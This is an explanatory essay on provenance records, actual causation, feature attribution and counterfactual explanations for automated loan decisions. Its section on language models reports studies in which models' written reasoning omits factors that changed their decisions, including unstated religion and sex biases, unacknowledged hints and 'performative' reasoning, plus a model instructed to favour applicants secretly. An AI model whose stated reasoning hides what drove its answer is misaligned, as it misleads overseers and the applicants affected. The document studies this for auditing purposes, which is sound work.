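The U variables represent things that might go wrong. XOR means "one or the other but not both", so a U of 0 changes nothing and a U of 1 reverses the result. If the oven explodes, U3 is 1 and good batter produces no cake. (Taken literally, an exploding oven would also bake a cake from an empty pan, but Cheney describes the model as simplistic.)

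A provenance graph of the same cake has almost the same boxes and lines, but it lacks the formulas to the right of each `:=` sign. A reader can see from the graph that mixing used water and flour, but not that mixing would have failed if either had been missing.

An intervention fixes a variable X at a chosen value x and uses the formulas to recalculate everything that depends on X. Cheney writes the altered model as M[X := x]. Setting Water to 0 makes Mix, Batter, Bake and Cake 0. Setting Batter to 0 also makes Cake 0, but Mix and the ingredients stay at 1, as if someone had mixed the ingredients properly and then dropped the bowl. They stay at 1 because the intervention disconnects Batter from the variables that normally determine it.

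### Actual causes

An obvious test for a cause, whether the outcome would have been different without it, sometimes fails. In slides for a talk on the paper, Cheney uses a case in which the baker has neither water nor eggs. Adding only one of them would not produce a cake, so according to the test neither shortage caused the failure.

Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by allowing other variables to change too. Suppose that X = x is the suspected cause and Y = y is the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if it meets three conditions:

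1. X = x and Y = y are both true of what happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with values w′, and a different value x′ for X, such that:
   - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ changes Y; and
   - (b) keeping X at x and setting W to w′ leaves Y at y, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their original values.
3. If X consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

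Condition 2(b) ensures that the change in the outcome comes from changing X and not just from changing W. For the missing water, W is Eggs, set to 1. With eggs, adding water produces a cake, which satisfies 2(a), and leaving the water out still produces no cake, which satisfies 2(b). The missing water is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so are the missing eggs.

If a lender requires both a steady income and a clean credit record, and an applicant has neither, the refusal has two actual causes. Correcting only one of them will not get the applicant the loan.

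### What a record allows someone to predict

Cheney then asks how well a provenance graph represents the process behind it. Suppose that a process f runs on an input u and leaves a graph G_u. If someone supplies a function for every step named in the graph, the graph becomes a program that can run again, on the same input or a different one. In slightly simplified notation, it may meet one of three standards:

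| Standard | Requirement, for every u | What the graph predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise approximation | G_u(u) = f(u) | The results of the original run |
| Local approximation | G_u(u) = f(u) under every intervention | How the original run would have changed if someone had altered its variables |
| Global approximation | G_u(v) = f(v) for every input v, under every intervention | Every possible run |

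Pointwise approximation is easy to achieve but gives almost no information about how a process works. Suppose a process starts with X = 3 and has two steps, Y := X + 1 and Z := Y × 2. A record with only the values Y = 4 and Z = 8 is correct pointwise, but it is not a local approximation because nobody could tell from it that changing Y to 10 would change Z to 20.

Local approximation is in turn weaker than global approximation. Cheney's example is a process that calculates (x + y) to the power u, recorded in graphs that can contain only addition and multiplication. When u is 2, the graph (x + y) × (x + y) correctly predicts the effect of changing x or y, but it gives the wrong answer when u is 3. No single graph of this kind is right for every u.

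An applicant who asks what would have changed the decision needs a local approximation whose variables are the application data. It must predict what this version of the model would do with an altered application, but it need not predict what next year's model would do. The trace of loan 48 does not provide this. It contains the result, which is enough for pointwise approximation, but it only names the step `ex:classify_loans/48` and does not include the function that the step applies.

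### Two models with the same trace

Suppose that two lenders ask for the same three facts. I is 1 if the applicant earns more than $60,000, H is 1 if the applicant owns a home, and P is 1 if the applicant lives in one of the lender's preferred postcodes. Both lenders approve scores of 60 or more, but they use different models:

```
Model A: score = 50*I + 30*H
Model B: score = 50*I + 30*H + 40*P
```

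An applicant with a good income, no home and the wrong postcode (I = 1, H = 0, P = 0) scores 50 with both models, and both lenders refuse the loan. The first lender records this trace:

```
entity(ex:features/9, [ln:I=1, ln:H=0, ln:P=0])
activity(ex:score_application/9)
used(ex:score_application/9, ex:features/9, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:score_application/9, ex:machine/1, ex:model/A)
entity(ex:decision/9, [ln:score=50, ln:result='ln:rejected'])
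wasGeneratedBy(ex:decision/9, ex:score_application/9, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:decision/9, ex:features/9)
```

The second lender's trace is identical except that it has `ex:model/B` in place of `ex:model/A`. The models respond differently to interventions:

| Intervention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, refused | 50, refused |
| H := 1 | 80, approved | 80, approved |
| P := 1 | 50, refused | 90, approved |
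| I := 0 | 0, refused | 0, refused |

Renting is an actual cause of the refusal at both lenders. The postcode is an actual cause only at the second, where living elsewhere would have got the applicant the loan. The applicant's good income counted in their favour, so it is not a cause of either refusal. Yet the derivation in each trace leads back to a list containing all three facts.

No program could distinguish these cases using only the trace, because the only difference is a name. If a lender's software ignores that name when it generates a sentence about the postcode's effect, it will produce the same sentence for both models, and the sentence will be false for one of them. Recording more detail about who ran the software, and when, would not help.

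A large archive of traces might show which model the lender was using, if it included the result of another applicant with I = 1 and H = 0 who lived in a preferred postcode. But the published trace of loan 48 lists 18 features, and few applicants are likely to match on 17 of them. Comparing applicants who match on fewer features could mislead, because people in preferred postcodes may also earn more.

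### Keeping the model as well

The lender can recover the missing information if it stores a runnable copy of the model. It can then change P to 1, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score rises to 90. To do this, it needs the exact version of the model, the thresholds and the code that prepares the features.

It also needs a computer on which the old software still works. Huynh and colleagues recorded that the machine in the loan demonstrator ran Python 3.6.8 on Linux, which would help someone rebuild the system. Cheney points out that this environment is in effect another input, and that nobody can record all of it. He also considers a stored program and its data "nearly useless as an explanation" for people who are not experts in debugging. Somebody still has to choose the experiments, run them and describe the results.

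Suppose the plant operator asks whether the model would have approved $25,000 without an officer's review. To test this, the lender should change the amount in the application and rerun every later step, which it can do only if it has kept the functions for those steps too. The feature list for loan 48 includes both the loan amount and the monthly instalment, so changing only the amount there would leave the instalment at $871.54, the repayment on a $35,000 loan. At the same interest rate, the instalment on $25,000 should be about $622.53, and the lender might also have offered a different rate.

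Officer 112's review is one of the later steps, and the lender cannot store it as a function. The lender could show the officer an altered application, but the officer might remember the original or be in a different mood. Any reasons the officer wrote down at the time are probably better evidence.

Even when the model is stored, the trace is useful because it can show which of several possible causes took effect. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, in *WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, use a standard example in which Alice and Bob both throw rocks at a bottle and Alice's rock gets there first. Alice's rock broke the bottle, although Bob's would have broken it otherwise. Similarly, a lender's software might immediately refuse anyone with a bankruptcy and calculate a score only for everyone else. Some applicants with a bankruptcy would also have scored too low. If the trace for such an applicant has no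 scoring step, it shows that the bankruptcy caused the refusal.

### Why following links finds too much

Programs usually search a provenance graph by following its links. Cheney writes the rules for doing this in Datalog, a simple language for drawing conclusions from stored facts:

```
x wasDerivedFrom y   :-  x wasGeneratedBy p  AND  p used y
x wasDerivedFrom+ y  :-  x wasDerivedFrom y
                         OR (x wasDerivedFrom z AND z wasDerivedFrom+ y)
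```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the plus sign marks a chain of one or more derivations. Cheney calls these rules "complete, but unsound" as a way of finding actual causes. They are complete because a search that follows every link will find every actual cause, and unsound because it will also return things that caused nothing, such as the postcode at the first lender.

Part of this criticism is too harsh on the OPM. Cheney says the standard treats an output as derived from everything its process used, but Moreau and colleagues say in version 1.1 that someone has to assert each derivation explicitly. PROV has the same requirement.

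Even if every recorded derivation is a causal link, the first item in a chain may not be a cause of the last. Suppose that someone applies to a lender online, so software checks the payslip. The online application caused the software check, and the software check caused the lender to mark the income as verified. But applying online did not cause the income to be verified, because a clerk would have checked the payslip and verified the income if the person had applied at a branch.

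Better Datalog rules would not solve this. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard, even when every variable is either 0 or 1. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A fixed set of Datalog rules always runs in polynomial time, so if that belief is correct, no such set can identify the actual causes in every graph.

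This result concerns the worst case, so it matters less to a lender than it might seem. If the 18 features of loan 48 had only two possible values each, a computer could try all 262,144 combinations. The lack of a function for the model is a more serious obstacle, because more computing can't make up for it.

Cheney calls these conclusions "not deep", since they apply known results to informal claims about provenance, and says that another theory of causation might lead to different ones. Meliou and colleagues give a reason to consider alternatives. They show that adding a step that only copies a value, which a lender could do by saving the value to a second file, can change which things count as actual causes. In their example, Y1 is "A or not B" and Y is "Y1 or B", so Y is always 1 and A is not a cause of it. If a new variable copies B and passes the copy to Y, an intervention can set the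 copy to 0 while B stays at 1. Y then depends on A, so A counts as an actual cause of Y, even though A could never have changed the result.

A proposed stricter definition, functional causes, allows only a process's inputs to be causes. Every functional cause is an actual cause, but some actual causes are not functional causes, so the two definitions can identify different causes for the same decision.

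The example of the two lenders works for any theory in which causes depend on what would have happened with different inputs. A theory that counted everything physically involved in a decision as a cause would be easier to apply to a trace, but an applicant could not use it to work out what to change.

### "Syntactic usage" and the word "impacted"

Huynh and colleagues recognised this limitation. Their loan demonstrator can show applicants which of their data the lender excluded. They describe this explanation as being about "syntactic usage", meaning whether data went into the pipeline. Data that went in may not have affected the decision. To find out whether it did, they suggest calculating how much each input contributed, which requires a better understanding of the model.

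An applicant can rely on such an explanation more to rule out a cause than to identify one. Every actual cause lies along the links, so if a complete trace has no path from the job title to the model's output, the job title did not cause that output. But an input that does have a path to the output may have had no effect on it. The first lender in the example could truthfully list the postcode among the data it used, and the applicant might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the postcode had affected the decision.

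PLEAD's sentence about credit records goes further than the evidence in the trace, because the word "impacted" rests only on a chain of derivations in the software by Huynh and colleagues. Suppose the scoring model ignores late payments more than two years old, and an applicant's only late payment is three years old. The score still derives from the credit report, and the report still derives from the late payment, so the software would produce the same sentence. The applicant might spend weeks disputing a record that made no difference to the score. In the United States, a lender that copied the sentence into its reasons for refusal could name a factor it never scored.

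A bank could avoid this by writing "We calculated your score from a credit report that included a late payment", which the trace supports. To keep the word "impacted", it should delete the late payment from a copy of the report and recalculate the score.

However, deleting one record at a time can miss causes. If the model deducts a total of 20 points for one or more late payments, an applicant with two would still lose 20 points if either record were deleted. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, both late payments are actual causes, because deleting either record changes the score once the other is gone.

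### Causes of a database answer

Database researchers can apply this definition exactly because they know the query that produced an answer. Why-provenance identifies sets of rows sufficient to produce an answer. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) goes further by defining which rows caused the answer and how much each one mattered.

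The following example is invented but has the same form as one of theirs. A lender has a table called `records`, with three rows: Ana has a default, Ben has a late payment, and Ben has a missed payment. A second table, `adverse`, lists the types of record that count against people, which include all three. A query finds everyone with at least one adverse record:

```
SELECT DISTINCT r.applicant
FROM records r, adverse a
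WHERE r.type = a.type
```

The answer is Ana and Ben. To find out why, the user first divides the rows into endogenous ones, which might be causes, and exogenous ones, which are not considered as causes. Here the rows in `records` are endogenous and those in `adverse` are exogenous.

A row is a counterfactual cause if deleting it alone removes the answer. It is an actual cause if there is a set of other endogenous rows, called a contingency and written Γ, such that the answer survives the deletion of Γ but not the further deletion of the row. The row's responsibility is

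```
ρ = 1 / (1 + number of rows in the smallest Γ)
```

and a row that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

| Answer | Row | Smallest contingency | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana, default | None | 1 |
| Ben | Ben, late payment | Ben, missed payment | 1/2 |
| Ben | Ben, missed payment | Ben, late payment | 1/2 |

Suppose the lender has confirmed Ben's missed payment and makes that row exogenous. Ben will be on the list with or without the late payment, so the late payment is no longer a cause and its responsibility falls to 0. It still appears in the why-provenance, because together with its row in `adverse` it would be enough to put Ben on the list. Meliou and colleagues also define causes for missing answers, so an applicant missing from an approval list could ask which additional rows would have put them on it.

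Responsibility is most useful when an answer depends on many rows. In one of Meliou and colleagues' examples, a user looks up the genres of films directed by "Burton", meaning Tim Burton, and is surprised to find Music and Musical in the results. Together, these two answers depend on 137 rows. For Musical, the rows with the highest responsibility are those for the film *Sweeney Todd*, which Tim Burton did direct, and for three directors called Burton. The user can see from these rows that the query matched other directors called Burton as well as Tim Burton.

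A row with high responsibility can still be correct. In *Bringing Provenance to its Full Potential using Causal Reasoning*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and Suciu search a dataset compiled automatically from the web for the official languages of countries that have more than one. Greek appears unexpectedly, and three rows share the top responsibility of 0.5. Two wrongly list English as an official language of Greece and Greek as an official language of Egypt. The third correctly lists Greek as an official language of Greece. A person still has to check the rows, but there are only a few. The method would work less well if the dataset contained many mistakes about Greece, because each would then have a lower responsibility.

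These causes are also much easier to compute than actual causes in general. For conjunctive queries, which look for rows that meet several conditions at once, Meliou and colleagues prove that another database query can find all the causes quickly. Calculating responsibility is harder, and is NP-hard for some conjunctive queries. According to *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015), finding causes is still tractable when several conjunctive queries are combined with "or", but deciding whether a row's responsibility exceeds a given level is NP-complete.

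A lender could use these methods for the parts of its pipeline that are queries, such as a filter for adverse records, but not for a trained model. They are better suited to school places. Chris ranked 33rd and the last place went to the child ranked 18th, so he would have got in if 15 of the 32 children ahead of him had not applied. By the same formula, each of those 32 children has a responsibility of 1/15 for his refusal. That figure is correct, but his parents would probably rather know how close to the school they would have needed to live.

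## Adding explanations of the model itself to the record

The trace of loan 48 records the model's whole calculation as a single activity, `ex:classify_loans/48`. To explain the estimate of 35.4 per cent, the lender has to add information about what happened inside it. The lender can use a model simple enough to record step by step, calculate how much each feature contributed, or search for changes that would have altered the decision. If the model is a neural network, the lender can also examine its internal computation.

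### Models simple enough to record in full

Model A, from the example of the two lenders, gives 50 points for an income above $60,000 (I) and 30 for owning a home (H), and approves scores of 60 or more. The lender could record the scoring of the refused applicant like this:

```
entity(ex:points/9/income,
       [ln:rule="50 if I=1, otherwise 0", ln:points=50])
entity(ex:points/9/home,
       [ln:rule="30 if H=1, otherwise 0", ln:points=0])
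activity(ex:add_points/9)
used(ex:add_points/9, ex:points/9/income, -)
used(ex:add_points/9, ex:points/9/home, -)
entity(ex:score/9, [ln:score=50])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:score/9, ex:add_points/9, -)
```

The rules are the important addition because they let anyone work out that a homeowner with the same income would have scored 80. Without them, the record would show the points the applicant received but not the points available.

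Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, tested whether someone could rebuild a model from its PROV record. They used the yProv4ML library to save a linear regression's data, its cleaning steps and the line it fitted, then followed the record in Excel and got the same line. The test was easy because the model had only one input, but it still showed that the library had no proper place for cleaning steps. The researchers had to store these steps as model parameters, where an auditor might not look.

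A record of every step is useful only if somebody can read it. A lender could record every branch of a model with 500 decision trees, but the plant operator would learn nothing from it. In favour of simple models, *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a complete explanation of a complex model could be used in place of the model. Any shorter explanation therefore leaves something out. A simple model may be less accurate, however, which a lender can check by testing both kinds on the same past loans.

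### How much each feature contributed

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. The best-known methods, including SHAP, use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the winnings of a game among its players. For a feature i, the value is

```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
       S
```

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every group S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's score given only the features in S, so the last bracket is the change in score from adding i. The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

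A model cannot run with features missing, so something has to stand in for them. Suppose that the lenders use the averages for all their applicants: 0.6 for I, 0.5 for H and 0.5 for P, which is 1 for a preferred postcode. Model B uses the same points as model A and adds 40 for P. The refused applicant has I = 1, H = 0 and P = 0. The postcode's contribution in model B comes from four comparisons:

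| Features already known | Weight | Score before learning P | Score after learning P = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 65 | 45 | −20 |
| I | 1/6 | 85 | 65 | −20 |
| H | 1/6 | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| I and H | 1/3 | 70 | 50 | −20 |

The change is always −20 because the model simply adds up points. The same calculation for the other features gives:

| Model | Average score | I | H | P | Applicant's score |
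|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | +20 | −15 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 65 | +20 | −15 | −20 | 50 |

The contributions account exactly for the difference between the average score and the applicant's. They also distinguish the two models, which the traces could not do. At the second lender, the postcode counted against the applicant more than renting did.

For a more complex model, the change would vary from row to row. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains why filling the gaps with averages would also be wrong. The software should instead compare the applicant with many real people, one at a time, and average the results. The two approaches give the same result for linear models like these.

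Renting has a contribution of −15, but owning a home would raise the applicant's score by 30, because the −15 is relative to the average for a group in which half rent. An applicant could easily misread the −15 and expect buying a home to raise the score to 65, when it would raise it to 80.

### What would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different result, for example that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The CJEU later suggested something similar in CK's case. Wachter and colleagues find such statements by solving an optimisation problem:

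```
min  max   λ (f(x′) − y′)²  +  d(x, x′)
 x′   λ

d(x, x′) = Σ  |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k
           k
```

The real application is x, the altered one is x′, f is the model and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises an altered application that misses the target, and the second penalises one that differs a lot from the original. The software solves the problem repeatedly, with a larger λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature usually varies, so a $1,000 change in income counts for less if incomes vary widely. This distance also favours changing a few features over changing many slightly, which makes the answer easier to explain.

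For the refused applicant, the target score is 60. If the software treats the three facts as ordinary numbers and weights them equally, the nearest solution for both models is I = 1.2, which is meaningless because I can only be 0 or 1. MAD doesn't work either, because 60 per cent of applicants have I = 1, so the MAD of I is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. For yes-or-no facts, it is better to try the permitted values and count how many facts have to change. No combination scores exactly 60, so the search should accept any score of 60 or more.

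For model A, the smallest change that leads to approval is owning a home. For model B, living in a preferred postcode would also lead to approval, and the search ranks the two changes equally because each alters one fact.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with impossible values when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The dataset coded race as 0 or 1, but the first search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer solution. For one Black student, the result was that the predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

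That answer is evidence that the network used race. The network may also have used race when an answer leaves it out, since other changes may have been smaller. If the second lender told the applicant only about owning a home, the statement would be true but would hide the effect of the postcode.

### Recording an explanation in PROV

An explanation of this kind is the output of another program, so it needs provenance of its own. In PROV, it can be an entity generated by a separate activity:

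```
entity(ex:settings/3, [ex:method="interventional Shapley",
       ex:explained_output="score", ex:random_seed=17])
activity(ex:explain/9)
used(ex:explain/9, ex:decision/9, -)
used(ex:explain/9, ex:features/9, -)
used(ex:explain/9, ex:model/B, -, [prov:role="model explained"])
used(ex:explain/9, ex:applicants/2026, -,
     [prov:role="background data"])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:explain/9, ex:machine/1, ex:settings/3)
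entity(ex:attribution/9, [prov:type='ex:FeatureAttribution',
       ex:average_score=65, ex:I=20, ex:H=-15, ex:P=-20])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:attribution/9, ex:explain/9, -)
```

An auditor with the stored model, background data and settings can run the method again and should get the same figures. The random seed matters because many programs sample combinations of features instead of trying them all. Even without the model, an auditor can check that 65 + 20 − 15 − 20 = 50.

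*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist that is a good guide to which attributes to record. Besides the items above, it covers how the method treats missing features, whether the explanation changes when the model's learned parameters are replaced with random ones, and which known weaknesses apply. In their worked example, a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference records, Sarpong and Commey disclose that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect.

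PROV cannot state what would have happened, but a counterfactual can still go into the record, because running the model on an altered application is something that did happen:

```
entity(ex:what_if/9/1, [prov:type='ex:HypotheticalApplication',
       ln:I=1, ln:H=1, ln:P=0])
activity(ex:rerun/9/1)
used(ex:rerun/9/1, ex:what_if/9/1, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:rerun/9/1, ex:machine/1, ex:model/B)
entity(ex:what_if_result/9/1, [ln:score=80])
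wasGeneratedBy(ex:what_if_result/9/1, ex:rerun/9/1, -)
```

The label `ex:HypotheticalApplication` keeps other software from treating the rerun as a real application and sending an approval letter. Vonderhaar and colleagues also saved counterfactuals to a provenance record for a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. They could rebuild the linear regression from its record, but not this model.

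### Whether the explanations are true of the model

Reproducing an explanation shows that the lender ran the method it described, but not that the method was a good choice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically.

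Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. SHAP, for example, compares a person with other people, while LIME fits a simple model to invented cases close to that person's. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same output with the same baseline before concluding that they really disagree. But some explanations are wrong. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used formal logic to check explanations against the models they described. When the check allowed for known relationships between inputs, correctness was mostly above 80 per cent for SHAP but only above 40 per cent for LIME.

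The Shapley value also comes in several versions. It is provably the only way to share out a game's winnings that satisfies certain conditions, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that there are many ways to turn a model into a game. One choice is whether knowing one feature should affect the guess about another. Suppose that everyone in the preferred postcodes owns a home and nobody else does. Learning P = 0 then reveals that H = 0, and a conditional Shapley value splits the −15 for renting equally between postcode and home ownership, so postcode gets −7.5 although Model A never uses it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example with a linear model.

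The interventional version, which changes each feature independently, gives the postcode an attribution of 0. It is the better choice for an American refusal notice, because a lender may name only factors it scored. But it may run the model on people who could not exist, such as a homeowner in a postcode where nobody owns a home.

The comparison group matters just as much. With invented averages for three other groups, model B gives the same applicant these contributions:

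| Comparison group | Average I, H, P | I | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | +20 | −15 | −20 |
| A region with more homeowners | 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 | +20 | −24 | −20 |
| People outside preferred postcodes | 0.6, 0.5, 0 | +20 | −15 | 0 |
| Renters outside preferred postcodes | 0.6, 0, 0 | +20 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. Depending on the group, the main reason for the refusal is the postcode, renting, or nothing at all.

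### Whether a lender can choose a convenient explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable when the parties have opposing interests. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a lender facing a complaint may want the one that is hardest to contest. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person, so a lender could mention income every time and never mention age.

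The lender can also influence explanations by choosing the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model that agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In another test, they could hardly distinguish the explanations of a 96 per cent accurate model from those of a model trained on random labels. They conclude that a complex model contains no single true reason for a decision, and that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test it directly.

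This is good advice for a regulator. Model B approves anyone with at least two of the three advantages, so the postcode determines the outcome for everyone who has exactly one of the other two. If income and home ownership are independent, that is half of all applicants. A regulator could discover this by changing only the postcode in many applications, without reading any explanations.

It is less useful to applicants, who cannot query the model and still need to know why the lender refused them. The argument also applies less to counterfactuals than to attributions. There may be 100 counterfactuals for a decision, but anyone with the model can check whether each is true. The main danger is that lenders might disclose only some of them. A regulator could limit this by requiring lenders to disclose every change to a single feature, from a fixed list, that would have led to approval. For model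 B, this would reveal that the postcode was one such feature.

A lender could also commit to one method, one comparison group and one set of settings before it receives any applications. Timestamped PROV records would then show whether it had switched methods for an awkward case. The lender could still choose settings that suit it across all cases, so the regulator would do better to specify the comparison group. Otherwise, as Chung and colleagues warn, the duty to explain could become a "box-ticking" exercise.

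### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A true explanation of a model can still be bad advice. Model B would approve the applicant if they lived in a preferred postcode, but moving there might mean a higher rent and less money to repay the loan. The postcode's effect on the score doesn't mean that it affects repayment. Sarpong and Commey describe reading an attribution as a causal effect in the world as a pervasive mistake, and say that claims about such effects need a separate causal model.

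Wachter and colleagues deliberately used no causal model. Their method changes features as if they were independent, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also had in mind people checking their data for errors, for whom assuming independence is reasonable. If a credit file wrongly lists a default, correcting it does not change the person's income.

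An explanation of a refusal should give the cause in the model, because the applicant is asking what the lender did. When a lender advises applicants about future applications, it should suggest only changes they can make, and rerun the whole pipeline with those changes. It should also warn them that the model may have changed by the time they reapply.

### When a language model states its own reasons

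A lender could instead use a language model to assess applications. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to supply the reasons that a PROV trace lacks. To test whether that text reflects what drove the answer, researchers have changed the input and checked whether the text mentions the change.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in pairs that differed in one respect, and looked for factors that affected decisions but that the models rarely cited. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one answer and as acceptable in the other.

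Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, though their stated reasoning usually did not show it, and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. The altered applications may have differed in unintended ways, although the team filtered out many that did. To test the method, the team instructed a model to favour certain applicants secretly, and the method detected 85 per cent of these planted biases. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion or sex, so a lender that audited only the stated reasoning could miss an unlawful factor.

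Other experiments add a hint to an exam question, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A lender that stored only the final answer would therefore lose much of this evidence.

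These rates are imprecise, since Young's results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when three ways of judging acknowledgement were applied to the same cases. Most of the models in these studies are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. There is some evidence that training models to reason helps. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. But Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unstated biases in a reasoning model as in a similar model without that training.

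Stated reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies support this, but others show that the reasoning can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A loan decision may be easy enough for a model to make without any written steps.

A lender can test the reasoning case by case. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning necessary if altering it changes the answer. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors identified as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies. For example, if the reasoning attributes a refusal to the size of the loan, the lender can rerun the application with a smaller one.

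In PROV, the reasoning should be an entity generated by the same activity as the decision. The lender should record the decision as derived from the reasoning only if a test supports that, because the application may have affected the decision directly. To make the test repeatable, the lender should also record the prompt, the model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

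### Looking inside a language model

Circuit tracing examines a model's internal computation instead of its text. Researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but has parts that people can interpret, called features (these differ from the input features of a credit model). For one prompt, they draw a graph that links its words to the active features, and those features to possible next words. *ADAG* (2026) describes a version that keeps only components whose contribution exceeds a threshold. The result looks like a provenance graph, except that its links have weights.

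*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced that feature with one for California in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". This intervention confirmed that the feature affected the answer, which had been only a hypothesis based on the graph.

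Even then, the features belong to the replacement model, which may imitate the original's output without working in the same way. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, warns that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict how the original model behaves, so it tests the graph's links in the original model. Circuit tracing also takes a lot of human work for each prompt. The Dallas question takes only two steps, while a loan file has dozens of facts that could interact. A lender could therefore investigate a few disputed cases this way, but not explain every refusal.

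Anthropic's natural language autoencoders take less work to use. One copy of a model describes an internal state in English, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The reconstructions capture about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in these states. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct a state and still be wrong about what the state does. Interventions provide some independent support for the descriptions. When researchers edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered the model's state to match, the model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. A lender that stores such a description should therefore label it as a hypothesis and link it to any intervention that tested it.

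### Tracing an output to training data

These descriptions have also led researchers back to training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated English-speaking users as if they were Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states pointed to the problem, and researchers then found training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers.

Training-data attribution searches for such examples directly, by working out how an output would change if the model had learned from different data. The exact method is to remove an example and train the model again. Suppose a very simple model estimates an applicant's risk as the share of similar past borrowers who defaulted. If four out of ten defaulted, the estimate is 40 per cent. Without one of those defaults, it would be three out of nine, or 33 per cent. If the lender refuses anyone above 35 per cent, removing any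 one of the four defaults would reverse the refusal.

Retraining a large model without each example in turn would take too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example by using the model already trained. These estimates can be poor for complex networks. Removing one example at a time can also miss the effect of duplicates, as it can with late payments on a credit report. Even an exact result shows only that the model depended on an example, not that the example was wrong.

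A provenance record lists all the loans that the lender used to train its model, and attribution can narrow the list to a few worth checking. If one of the four loans recorded as defaults had in fact been repaid, the lender could correct the record, retrain the model and reconsider the refusal. It could do this only if it had kept the training data and recorded which version the model used.

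## Provenance records for decisions made by language-model agents

The lender in the loan example runs the same steps in roughly the same order for every applicant. An AI agent does not work like this. It is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out by calling a tool such as a database search, and uses the result to choose the next one. It may save notes in a memory that it can read weeks later, and hand parts of the task to other AI agents. (An AI agent is just one kind of agent in PROV's sense.)

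Suppose the lender lets an AI agent handle loan enquiries. The agent might fetch a credit file and ask a second agent to check a payslip for one applicant, then answer from memory for the next. Engineers wrote PLEAD's templates for steps they knew about in advance. A template with slots for an application, a credit history and a FICO score would have gaps if the agent skipped the credit history, and no slot for a phone bill the agent decided to look up.

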